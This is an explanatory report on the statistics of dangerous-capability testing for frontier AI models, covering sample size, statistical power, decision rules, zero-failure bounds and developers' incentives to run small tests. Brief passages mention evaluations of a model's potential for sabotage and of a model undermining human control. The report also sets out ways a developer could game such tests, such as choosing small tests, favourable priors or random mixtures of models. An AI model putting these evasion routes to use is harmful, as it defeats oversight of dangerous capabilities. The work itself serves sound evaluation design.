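# Small Samples and Low Statistical Power in Tests for Dangerous AI Capabilities

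## What must a test show before a model counts as below a danger threshold?

Before releasing a new AI model, the largest developers test whether it can do things that would make severe harm more likely, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and found that most work this way.

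A small test can give a wrong answer because luck strongly affects a score based on a few dozen tasks or people. Whether luck helps or hurts the developer depends on the burden of proof. The developer may have to prove that the model is below the threshold, or the model may count as below it unless there is proof from the test data that it is above.

### Who runs the tests, and what follows from them

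Developers mostly test their own models. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes internal teams doing the assessments and outside parties confirming or supplementing their work. Companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that these evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

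The company that develops a model usually decides whether it has crossed a danger threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and decides whether to treat a threshold as crossed. The group then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's top leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI (2026) still describes the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

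OpenAI defines two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs tighter security against theft and a review of the measures against misuse. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment.

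A negative result can affect whether a developer adds mitigations. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind write that they would typically use these evaluations to argue that a model lacks the capability needed for misuse, so misuse is implausible and the model needs no mitigations.

### Questions, agent tasks and trials with people

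The simplest tests are sets of questions with known answers. OpenAI's biological questions, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include laboratory troubleshooting. Sample size here means the number of questions, or items. A model's answers can also vary, so evaluators may ask it the same item several times, and each try is called an attempt. Developers also use these scores to compare a new model with an older one already assessed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists this as a common practice. The difference between the two scores is subject to the chance error in both.

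Other tests have the model work as an agent. It gets tools, such as a command line, and has to complete a task with many steps, such as finding a flaw in a program and then exploiting it. These tests tend to have few tasks because experts need much longer to write and check a task than a question. Running each task more times only partly makes up for this. Ten attempts at each of two tasks produce twenty results, but those results are little evidence of how the model would do on a third task.

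A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The Frontier Model Forum describes such trials as a common way to measure a model's effect on what people can achieve. The sample size that matters most is the number of participants. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two such trials. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 people did practical laboratory work, and the researchers found that AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage process.

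### From a threshold in words to a number

None of these tests measures the threshold directly, because developers write many of their thresholds in words. The following three definitions include no success rate. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model can give people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats. Google's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "sufficient uplift". In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

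A developer first has to choose a measurable stand-in for the danger threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold. Its decision also reflects "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Shah and colleagues likewise map each threshold to a concrete score. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. Any stand-in may track the real danger poorly, and adding more tasks of the same kind does not fix that.

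### Nine tasks out of twenty

Suppose a developer's stand-in for the danger threshold is the ability to solve more than half of all tasks of a certain kind. Evaluators write 20 such tasks and give the model one attempt at each, and it solves 9.

The score is 45%. What the developer wants to know, though, is the model's success rate over all tasks of that kind, and the 20 are only a sample of them. A different 20 might have suited the model better, and the same 20 might come out differently on a second run. Sampling error is the gap between the observed rate and the true one that arises in this way. Its typical size, the standard error, is

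√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the observed rate and n the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.45 × 0.55/20), or about 11 percentage points. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would solve 9 or fewer of the 20 in about 41% of such tests, so a score of 9 is weak evidence that the true rate is below half.

A confidence interval expresses the same uncertainty as a range. Statisticians construct a 95% interval so that, if the test were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. For 9 successes in 20 tasks, the exact calculation gives 23% to 68%. This calculation assumes the tasks are independent. If several of them require the same trick, the test provides less information than 20 independent tasks would, and the interval should be wider.

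Evaluators can wrongly conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, which is a false positive, or that it has not, which is a false negative. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real, so low power means frequent false negatives.

Calculating a test's power requires a rule for what counts as detection. Suppose the developer concludes that a model has crossed the threshold only when the whole 95% interval lies above 50%. With 20 tasks, the model must then solve at least 15. A model with a true success rate of 70%, well past the threshold, does this in about 42% of tests, which is the test's power against that model.

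The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real effect that the test would detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. In the example it is about 30 percentage points, so the true rate has to be around 80% for the test to detect, four times out of five, that it exceeds the 50% threshold. The same definitions apply to an uplift trial, where the effect is the difference in results between people with the model and people without it.

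### Shown, not shown, ruled out

The same result of 9 out of 20 supports different conclusions depending on the threshold. If the threshold were 20%, the whole interval from 23% to 68% would lie above it, and the test would have shown a crossing. If it were 75%, the whole interval would lie below it, and the test would have ruled out a crossing. At 50%, the threshold falls inside the interval, so the test has neither shown a crossing nor ruled one out.

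That last result is accurately described as "crossing not shown", but readers can easily mistake this for "crossing ruled out", especially when the score is below the threshold. The 153-person laboratory trial can be misread in the same way. "No significant effect" means that chance alone could plausibly explain the difference between the groups. The data could still be compatible with an effect large enough to matter, and the interval shows whether they are.

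Developers sometimes distinguish between determining that a model did not cross a threshold and confidently ruling the threshold out. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage rather than rely on those assessments alone. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) reported that it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, which calls for stronger safeguards. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

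### Three rules for deciding

When a result is inconclusive, the developer must still decide what to do, and needs a rule for deciding. Metrology, the science of measurement, has worked on this problem for decades, because laboratories must declare whether products meet a specification from imperfect measurements. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association of accreditation bodies, defines a decision rule as a rule that describes how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states whether a product conforms. The standard reference, JCGM (2012), contains three such rules that can be applied to AI testing.

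Under the must-demonstrate rule, the threshold counts as crossed only if the data show it beyond sampling error, so the developer gets the benefit of the doubt. Metrologists call this guarded rejection, and JCGM illustrates it with speeding tickets. If a radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, they should write tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

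Under the must-rule-out rule, a model counts as below the threshold only if the data rule out that it has crossed it, so an inconclusive result counts against the developer. Guarded acceptance is the equivalent rule for manufactured parts. A part passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by a safety margin, commonly twice the standard uncertainty. With that margin and normally distributed errors, the chance of accepting a part that is outside the limit is at most 2.3%.

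A third common rule compares the raw score with the threshold and ignores error. Metrologists call it simple acceptance, or shared risk, because near the limit the chance of a wrong verdict can be as high as 50% in either direction. They usually require the parties to judge first that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose, for instance no more than a third of the permitted error. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, explains why simple acceptance criteria cannot by themselves define a valid decision rule.

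For the 20-task test with a threshold of 50%, using 95% intervals, the rules divide the possible results like this:

| Decision rule | Treated as crossed | Counts as below | Verdict on 9 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must-demonstrate | 15 or more solved | 14 or fewer | Below |
| Raw score | 11 or more | 10 or fewer | Below |
| Must-rule-out | 6 or more | 5 or fewer | Treated as crossed |

Any score from 6 to 14 out of 20 gets opposite verdicts under the must-demonstrate and must-rule-out rules. This is why ILAC expects the laboratory and customer to agree on the rule before testing starts. ILAC also describes two verdicts between a clear pass and a clear fail, "conditional pass" and "conditional fail". A score of 9 out of 20 would be a conditional pass.

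AI developers' policies fit these rules only loosely. OpenAI's indicative thresholds come closest to the raw-score rule, because the framework's chapter on measuring capabilities gives no margin for sampling error. OpenAI does treat any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, but its reason is that people keep finding better ways to draw performance out of models. Google sets "alert thresholds" meant to go off early, which resembles a safety margin. This buffer is meant to catch a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and Google does not present it as an allowance for chance variation in test results. One of Google's lower-tier levels is worded as a must-rule-out rule. A model reaches that level when its stealth and situational awareness are such that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining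 human control.

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should require proof of danger or proof of safety. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies in other high-risk sectors do. Righetti also argues that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. However, a failed test is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been likely to pass it. With 20 tasks and a strict standard of proof, even a model well over the danger threshold can easily fail.

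## Why does a smaller test favor the developer when a crossing must be demonstrated?

When a crossing must be demonstrated, every inconclusive result counts as a verdict of "below", and smaller tests produce more inconclusive results. A developer whose model is over the threshold is therefore more likely to get that verdict with a smaller test.

To see how large the advantage is, suppose the threshold is again a 50% success rate and the model's true rate, unknown to the evaluators, is 60%.

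### Fifteen out of twenty

To demonstrate a crossing in a one-sided 5% test, the model needs a score that a model exactly at the threshold would reach by luck at most 5% of the time. A model at exactly 50% behaves like a fair coin. In 20 tosses, a fair coin gives 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time, which is slightly too often, and 15 or more heads 2.1% of the time. The model therefore has to solve at least 15 of the 20 tasks, the same cut-off that the 95% interval gave.

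A model with a true rate of 60% solves 12 of the 20 tasks on average. Its probability of solving exactly k of them is (20 choose k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(20−k), which comes to 7.5% for 15 tasks, 3.5% for 16, 1.2% for 17 and 0.4% for 18 or more. It therefore reaches the cut-off of 15 about 13% of the time, and the other 87% of tests are false negatives.

With 100 tasks the cut-off is 59, and the model reaches it about 62% of the time. With 500 tasks the cut-off is 269, and the model reaches it over 99% of the time. Luck affects the score less on a longer test, so the required score falls from 75% to 59% and then to 54%, and the model's own score stays closer to 60%.

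The other two rules give very different results for the same model. The table shows the chance of a correct verdict for this model and for one with a true rate of 40%, which is safely below the threshold.

| Decision rule | 60% model, 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks | 40% model, 20 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-demonstrate | 13% | 62% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
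| Raw score | 76% | 97% | over 99% | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| Must-rule-out | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 13% | 62% | over 99% |

Even with 20 tasks, the must-rule-out rule almost never clears the 60% model, but it also fails to clear the 40% model 87% of the time. The 40% model solves 8 tasks on average and must solve 5 or fewer to be cleared, so its developer will usually have to add safeguards that the model does not need. The raw-score rule makes errors with both models. It makes slightly fewer with the 40% model than with the 60% model, only because a tie, 10 out of 20, counts as below the threshold.

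With 500 tasks the three rules nearly always agree about both models, so the choice of rule matters much less.

### Models just over the threshold

A small test does little to protect a developer whose model is far over the threshold. With 20 tasks and the must-demonstrate rule, the chance of detecting a crossing is 99% if the model's true success rate is 90%, but only 6% if it is 55%.

The chance of detecting a crossing depends on the gap between the model's true rate and the threshold, measured in standard errors. For a rate near 50%, one standard error is about 11 percentage points with 20 tasks, 5 points with 100 and 2.2 points with 500. If the threshold is 50%, a model with a true rate of 60% is 0.9 standard errors above it with 20 tasks and 4.5 with 500. A one-sided 5% test requires a score roughly 1.6 standard errors above the threshold. Because the standard error shrinks with the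 square root of the number of tasks, evaluators need about four times as many tasks to detect a gap half as large. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detection takes about 150 tasks for a model at 60% and about 620 for one at 55%. Even with 500 tasks, a model at 51% goes undetected about 89% of the time.

Missing a model at 51% may do little harm, since it is barely more capable than one at 49%. Misses matter more when they are repeated over several releases. Suppose a developer releases three successive models, with true success rates of 55%, 60% and 70%, and gives each a fresh test. With 20 tasks per test, all three count as below the threshold about 48% of the time. With 100 tasks per test, that happens less than 1% of the time. The small test mainly delays the finding, and the delay can last for several releases if capabilities grow gradually.

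### What each extra task costs the developer

Let each task cost c, and let an adverse verdict cost C in safeguards, delay and lost sales. An adverse verdict here means that the developer has to treat the threshold as crossed. If A(n) is the probability of that verdict with n tasks, the developer's expected cost is

cn + C × A(n).

Under the must-demonstrate rule, A(n) rises with n for a developer above the threshold. Both parts of the sum grow with the size of the test, so the developer spends least by running the smallest test that others will accept. Under the must-rule-out rule, A(n) falls with n for a developer below the threshold, and extra tasks can save more than they cost. The next table uses invented costs of $1,000 per task and $10 million for an adverse verdict.

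| Tasks | 60% model under must-demonstrate | 40% model under must-rule-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.3 million | $8.8 million |
| 100 | $6.3 million | $3.9 million |
| 500 | $10.5 million | $0.5 million |

For the 40% model, increasing the test from 20 tasks to 100 is worthwhile if an adverse verdict costs more than about 160 times as much as a task. Increasing it from 100 to 500 is worthwhile if the verdict costs more than about 1,100 times as much as a task.

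A test can be too small to demonstrate a crossing at all. Under a 5% standard, even a perfect score on four tasks is not enough, because a model at exactly 50% solves all four 6.25% of the time. The chance of detecting a crossing also rises unevenly with the number of tasks, because cut-offs are whole numbers. With 18 tasks the cut-off is 13, and the 60% model reaches it about 21% of the time, more often than it reaches the cut-off of 15 with 20 tasks. A developer free to choose the exact number of tasks could exploit this.

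Even under the must-rule-out rule, a developer whose model is over the threshold has reason to want a small test, because the model can be cleared only by luck, and luck has more effect in small tests. The 60% model has about a 1% chance of failing all five tasks in a five-task test, which would clear it. In a 20-task test, it would have to solve 5 or fewer, which happens only 0.16% of the time. At the prices above, a 1% chance of avoiding a $10 million cost is worth about $100,000, and five tasks cost $5,000.

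### Liability, reputation and wanting to know

The calculation leaves out what happens to a developer after it releases a dangerous model without the right safeguards. Lawsuits and a damaged reputation may follow. If D is the expected loss to the developer from such a release, its total expected cost becomes

cn + C × A(n) + D × (1 − A(n)) = cn + D + (C − D) × A(n).

If D is larger than C, a developer above the threshold wants the test to detect the crossing and will pay for more tasks. If D is smaller than C, the developer still has an incentive to test less, though a weaker one than before. D covers only the developer's own losses, so it excludes uncompensated harm to outsiders.

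Developers may also want to know what their models can do, which the formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that the developer already knows whether the model is over the threshold, but an uncertain developer can still have an incentive to choose a small test. If it thinks success rates of 40% and 60% are equally likely, its chance of an adverse verdict under the must-demonstrate rule is about 6% with 20 tasks and about 50% with 500. If it cares only about the verdict, it still prefers the small test. If it wants to know what the model can do, it can run a large test privately and submit a small one. Only developers' actual assessments can show whether they act on these incentives.

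### How a water regulator reversed the burden

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has described the same incentive in its rules for wastewater. Laboratories expose animals or plants, such as water fleas and minnows, to diluted wastewater and compare their survival, growth or reproduction with those of a control group. Under the traditional method, the wastewater counts as toxic only if the difference is statistically significant. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) explains that this method limits false alarms to 5% but sets no limit on missed toxicity. As a result, the company or city discharging the water "has no incentive to generate more precise data" and is at a disadvantage if it does.

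EPA therefore introduced an optional alternative that starts by assuming the water is toxic. For long-term effects, the discharger must show that the organisms' average result is better than 75% of the control group's average. EPA tried the method on about 2,000 real tests and ran more than a million simulations. In simulated minnow tests where the wastewater had only a 10% effect, adding replicates (repeated test chambers) made the new method less likely to declare the water toxic and the old method more likely to do so. EPA (2024) still teaches that the method gives dischargers a reason to produce high-quality data.

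Evidence from California suggests that laboratories can meet the new demands, though some need larger tests. Staff at the California State Water Board found that four of six laboratories could keep false alarms at the 5% target with 10 replicates, and five could with 20.

The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* objects that this reversal presumes every sample toxic until proven otherwise and so raises dischargers' risk of false violations. EPA had tried to limit that risk by designing the test so that wastewater with a 10% effect should fail no more than 5% of the time. In exchange, EPA lets wastewater exactly at the toxicity limit pass between 5% and 25% of the time, depending on the organism.

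A similar compromise in the 20-task example would allow the must-rule-out rule up to a 25% chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold, which would move the cut-off from 5 successes to 7. The rule would then clear the 40% model 42% of the time instead of 13%, and the 60% model about 2% of the time instead of 0.16%.

### Economic theory: research as persuasion

Economists have studied what happens when the party that pays for research also profits from the decision based on it. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an "informer", such as a drug company, that pays to gather evidence, and an "evaluator", such as a regulator, that decides on approval. The informer gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it values evidence only as a means of persuasion. It stops gathering evidence once it has enough to persuade the evaluator,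 or when bad results make approval too unlikely to justify the expense.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, if the evaluator starts out favorable enough, it approves at once and the informer does no research. The must-demonstrate rule puts a developer in roughly that position, because the developer is cleared by default and evidence can only remove that clearance. Henry and Ottaviani leave liability and reputation out of their basic model, although they note that the analysis could include both.

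Other economists assume that the applicant already knows whether its product is good. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (2014), Tetenov worries that people can produce almost unlimited numbers of bad proposals, and that many will try if each proposal has a fair chance of passing the regulator's test by luck. An applicant with a bad product stays away only if its chance of approval, multiplied by the benefit, is less than the cost of the trial. The regulator should therefore set a bad product's chance of passing at the cost of the trial divided by the applicant's benefit from approval. A stricter test would also keep bad applicants away, but it would reject more good products. In *An economic theory of statistical testing* (2016), Tetenov calculates that the right rate for an average final-stage drug trial is about 15%, much more lenient than the customary 5%.

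The same formula gives a much stricter standard when tests are cheap and approval is valuable. In the invented example, 20 tasks cost $20,000 and clearance is worth $10 million, so the error rate should be 0.2%. Here, a developer that stays away adds the safeguards without trying to get its model cleared. With a test this small, the must-demonstrate rule cannot deter a developer from trying to get the 60% model cleared. That model gets clearance 87% of the time, so the 20 tasks would have to cost $8.7 million before trying became unprofitable.

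*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates how stakes change what a test result means. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that approves 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless, even though the test's error rates haven't changed.

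Bates and colleagues apply this reasoning to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming that the final trials cost $50 million in total. If approval requires two successful trials, testing a useless drug is unprofitable unless approval is worth something like $100 billion. If one success out of two trials is enough, as in a loose version of accelerated approval, a company would gain $444 million on average by testing a placebo worth $10 billion if approved. They add that a company trying to bluff would prefer "cheap, small trials", which cost less and leave more to chance. The developer of the 60% model would be taking the same gamble by testing it on five tasks.

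### Making small tests unattractive

One remedy is to require a minimum number of tasks. Economic theory also offers ways to let developers choose the test's size while removing the advantage of choosing a small one.

Tetenov shows that bad applicants still stay away when they can choose how much to spend on a trial, provided the regulator bases the error rate on that amount. A model then has to meet a stricter standard on a cheaper test. At the prices in the example, a model would pass a 20-task test only if it solved 3 tasks or fewer, a 100-task test only at 37 or fewer, and a 500-task test only at 231 or fewer. The 40% model would pass these tests about 2%, 31% and over 99% of the time, so its developer would have a strong reason to choose the largest. However, the regulator has to know roughly what clearance is worth, and spending is an imperfect guide to quality because a developer can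 spend a lot on a badly designed test.

Bates and colleagues propose replacing the single pass mark with a reward that grows with the evidence. They measure the evidence with an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. The regulator caps the applicant's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value, so an applicant with a bad product will, on average, earn back no more than it spent on the trial.

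For the 50% threshold, one such statistic starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 for every task the model fails and by 0.8 for every task it solves. The statistic cannot grow on average if the model is at or over the threshold. If a model solves exactly 40% of the tasks, the statistic reaches about 1.5 after 20 tasks, 7.5 after 100 and 23,600 after 500. If each task costs $1,000, the developer could earn up to $30,000 after 20 tasks, $750,000 after 100 and the full $10 million after 500. For an AI model, a regulator might limit the number of users instead of the profit.

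Developers could also keep adding tasks and stop when the score happens to look good. An ordinary 5% test does not allow for this, and repeated looks at the data raise the chance of passing by luck. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the e-value approach to applicants who can stop whenever they like. If a model is at or over the threshold, the statistic above has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the test goes on. The regulator can therefore promise rewards at fixed levels of evidence, and bad applicants will still not profit on average as long as the rewards, each divided by its level, add up to no more than the entry cost.

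Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, apply this approach to AI companies, which bear the burden of proof. In one experiment on classifiers that identify birds in photographs, a classifier that relied on the background could not earn back its entry fee, while one trained to avoid that shortcut reached the maximum reward as the sample grew.

They also prove that a regulator can keep out all non-compliant companies and keep in all compliant ones only if every random mixture of non-compliant models is non-compliant. A single success-rate threshold meets this condition, but a list of thresholds may not. Suppose a model must stay below 50% on both biology tasks and hacking tasks. One model solves 70% of the biology tasks and 20% of the hacking tasks, and a second does the reverse. A service that sends each request to one of them at random scores 45% on both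 and passes, although each model alone exceeds one threshold. The regulator can ban such mixtures, but it will then turn away some genuinely compliant models.

Testing for several dangers also raises the question of how strict each test should be. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus find that this depends on research costs. Each claim needs a stricter standard if an applicant can test many for the cost of one, but no correction for multiple testing is necessary if every claim adds its full cost.

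A very strict standard can also reduce the amount of research. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a higher bar for approval makes the informer give up sooner after bad results, because approval would take more research. An evaluator that can commit to a standard in advance should therefore choose a more lenient one than it would insist on if it could keep asking for more evidence. When research is costly enough, giving the informer more control can even be better for society, because the evaluator demands research without paying for it.

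In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) show how a regulator can calculate the significance threshold that best balances approving bad products against losing good ones when applicants decide strategically whether to apply. They check their model against data on drug approvals.

The severity of the possible harm limits how far a regulator can relax the standard. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, an evaluator that has to decide immediately approves only if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. If the harm from approving a bad product is 99 times the benefit from approving a good one, the evaluator must be at least 99% sure that the product is good. All these designs also depend on a regulator that can set the rule before testing and enforce it afterward. When an AI developer chooses the threshold, the size of the test and the decision rule itself, nobody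 else can correct its incentives.

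## How many failed attempts does it take to rule a capability out?

Under the must-rule-out rule, failing every task clears a model only if the test had enough tasks, and the number needed depends on the success rate to be ruled out. Five failures in a row can rule out a success rate of 50%, because a model with that rate would fail five straight tasks only 3% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row.

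When a model fails every attempt, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0, even if there were only three attempts. This would wrongly imply that the model could never succeed.

### The rule of three

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it fails all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The upper bound U is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

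(1 − U)^n = 0.05, which gives U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A model with a true success rate above U would fail all n attempts less than 5% of the time, so failing all n rules out such rates at the 5% level.

There is a shortcut. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − U) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and for small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U. The upper bound is therefore about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

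| Failed attempts, no successes | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval, like the one for 9 successes in 20 tasks, would extend to 17% after 20 failures.

Surgeons have made the mistake the rule is meant to prevent. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life, but the upper bound on that risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One report had called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues considered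 it premature or even irresponsible to say so on the strength of a single study.

If one attempt succeeds, evaluators need 473 attempts instead of 299 to rule out a success rate of 1%. They also can't plan 299 attempts and extend the test to 473 after seeing one success, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same zero-event bound for audits of AI-text detectors, warns that using the results to decide when to stop requires a sequential method. It also notes that the bound does not give a probability for the true rate.

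### Using what evaluators already know

Calculating such a probability requires a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using one. They revisit Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, although the old agent's known risk was 0.15%. With a prior that has a mean risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%, the upper bound after 167 patients is 0.11%.

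The answer depends heavily on the prior. Even using priors that statisticians regard as neutral, Winkler and colleagues found upper limits ranging from nearly zero to 1.8% for the 167 patients, and from nearly zero to 13% for a sample of 20. A developer free to choose its own prior could clear a model after very few attempts. A prior based on older models would also tend to be too optimistic, because newer models are usually more capable.

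Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound can mislead when used in a further calculation. A newborn screening program recorded about 13,000 correct negatives before its first positive result. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put that baby's chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the researchers' best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%. An AI evaluator could make the same error when a model unexpectedly succeeds at a dangerous task. If the scoring software has made no mistakes in 100 checks, using the rule-of-three bound of 3% as its error rate would make the success look more like a scoring error than it should.

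### Ten attempts at each of twenty tasks

Repeating tasks is an easy way to increase n, but repeats provide little information about other tasks. If a model tries twenty tasks ten times each and fails all 200 attempts, the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its average success rate on those twenty tasks.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike repeated attempts at the same task are. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. At 0, a repeat is as informative as an attempt at a new task, and at 1, all attempts at a task give the same result. With m attempts per task, the usual correction divides the total number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 attempts are as informative as about 36 independent ones.

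| Correlation within tasks | 200 attempts are worth | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 54 | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 7.9% |
| 0.77 | 25 | 11% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the correction is approximate. A more principled method is to model how success rates vary from task to task. If they follow a beta distribution with a correlation of 0.5, the upper bound is about 5%. If the model solves some tasks about half the time and can never solve the rest, the bound is about 7.5%. When every attempt fails, evaluators can't use the data to tell which pattern holds or to estimate the correlation. They have to take the correlation from other tests, and 8% is then a reasonable cautious bound.

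Evidence from ordinary benchmarks suggests that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. The lowest value came from an older model, GPT-4o, on the hardest GAIA tasks, where it succeeded only 6.6% of the time. Dangerous-capability tests with few successes may also have a low correlation, but evaluators can't assume that they do.

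If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, unlimited attempts at 20 tasks would give only as much information as 40 independent attempts, while one attempt at each of 200 different tasks would give the full 200. Mustahsan and colleagues show that a fixed number of runs always gives the most precise average when spread over as many tasks as possible. In their example with 400 runs, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

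Each repeated attempt counts as a full observation if the question concerns only the tasks in the test. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. 200 failures on the 20 tasks show that the average success rate on those tasks is below about 1.5%. But a capability threshold concerns what a model could do on tasks beyond the ones evaluators wrote.

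Refusals show a similar pattern. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused harmful requests. A single response matched the majority of 20 responses to the same prompt 92.5% of the time, so repeating most prompts added little. On the remaining prompts, a few attempts can miss a frequent failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), several models gave no unsafe answers to a large majority of prompts when researchers sampled each prompt three times. Three safe answers to a prompt are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63% on that prompt.

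### A statistical test for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, formalizes the must-rule-out rule as a one-sided hypothesis test. After k successes in n independent trials, evaluators conclude that a model's success rate is below a safety threshold p₀ only if a model with success rate p₀ would rarely get k or fewer successes. The zero-success bound is the case where k = 0.

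The power of a test for ruling out a capability is the chance that a model passes when the capability really is absent or rare enough. Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and a model passes only if it fails all 299 attempts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and one at 0.5% passes only 22% of the time, although both are below the threshold. Extending the test to 473 attempts and allowing one success raises these figures to 92% and 32%, while a model at 1% still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

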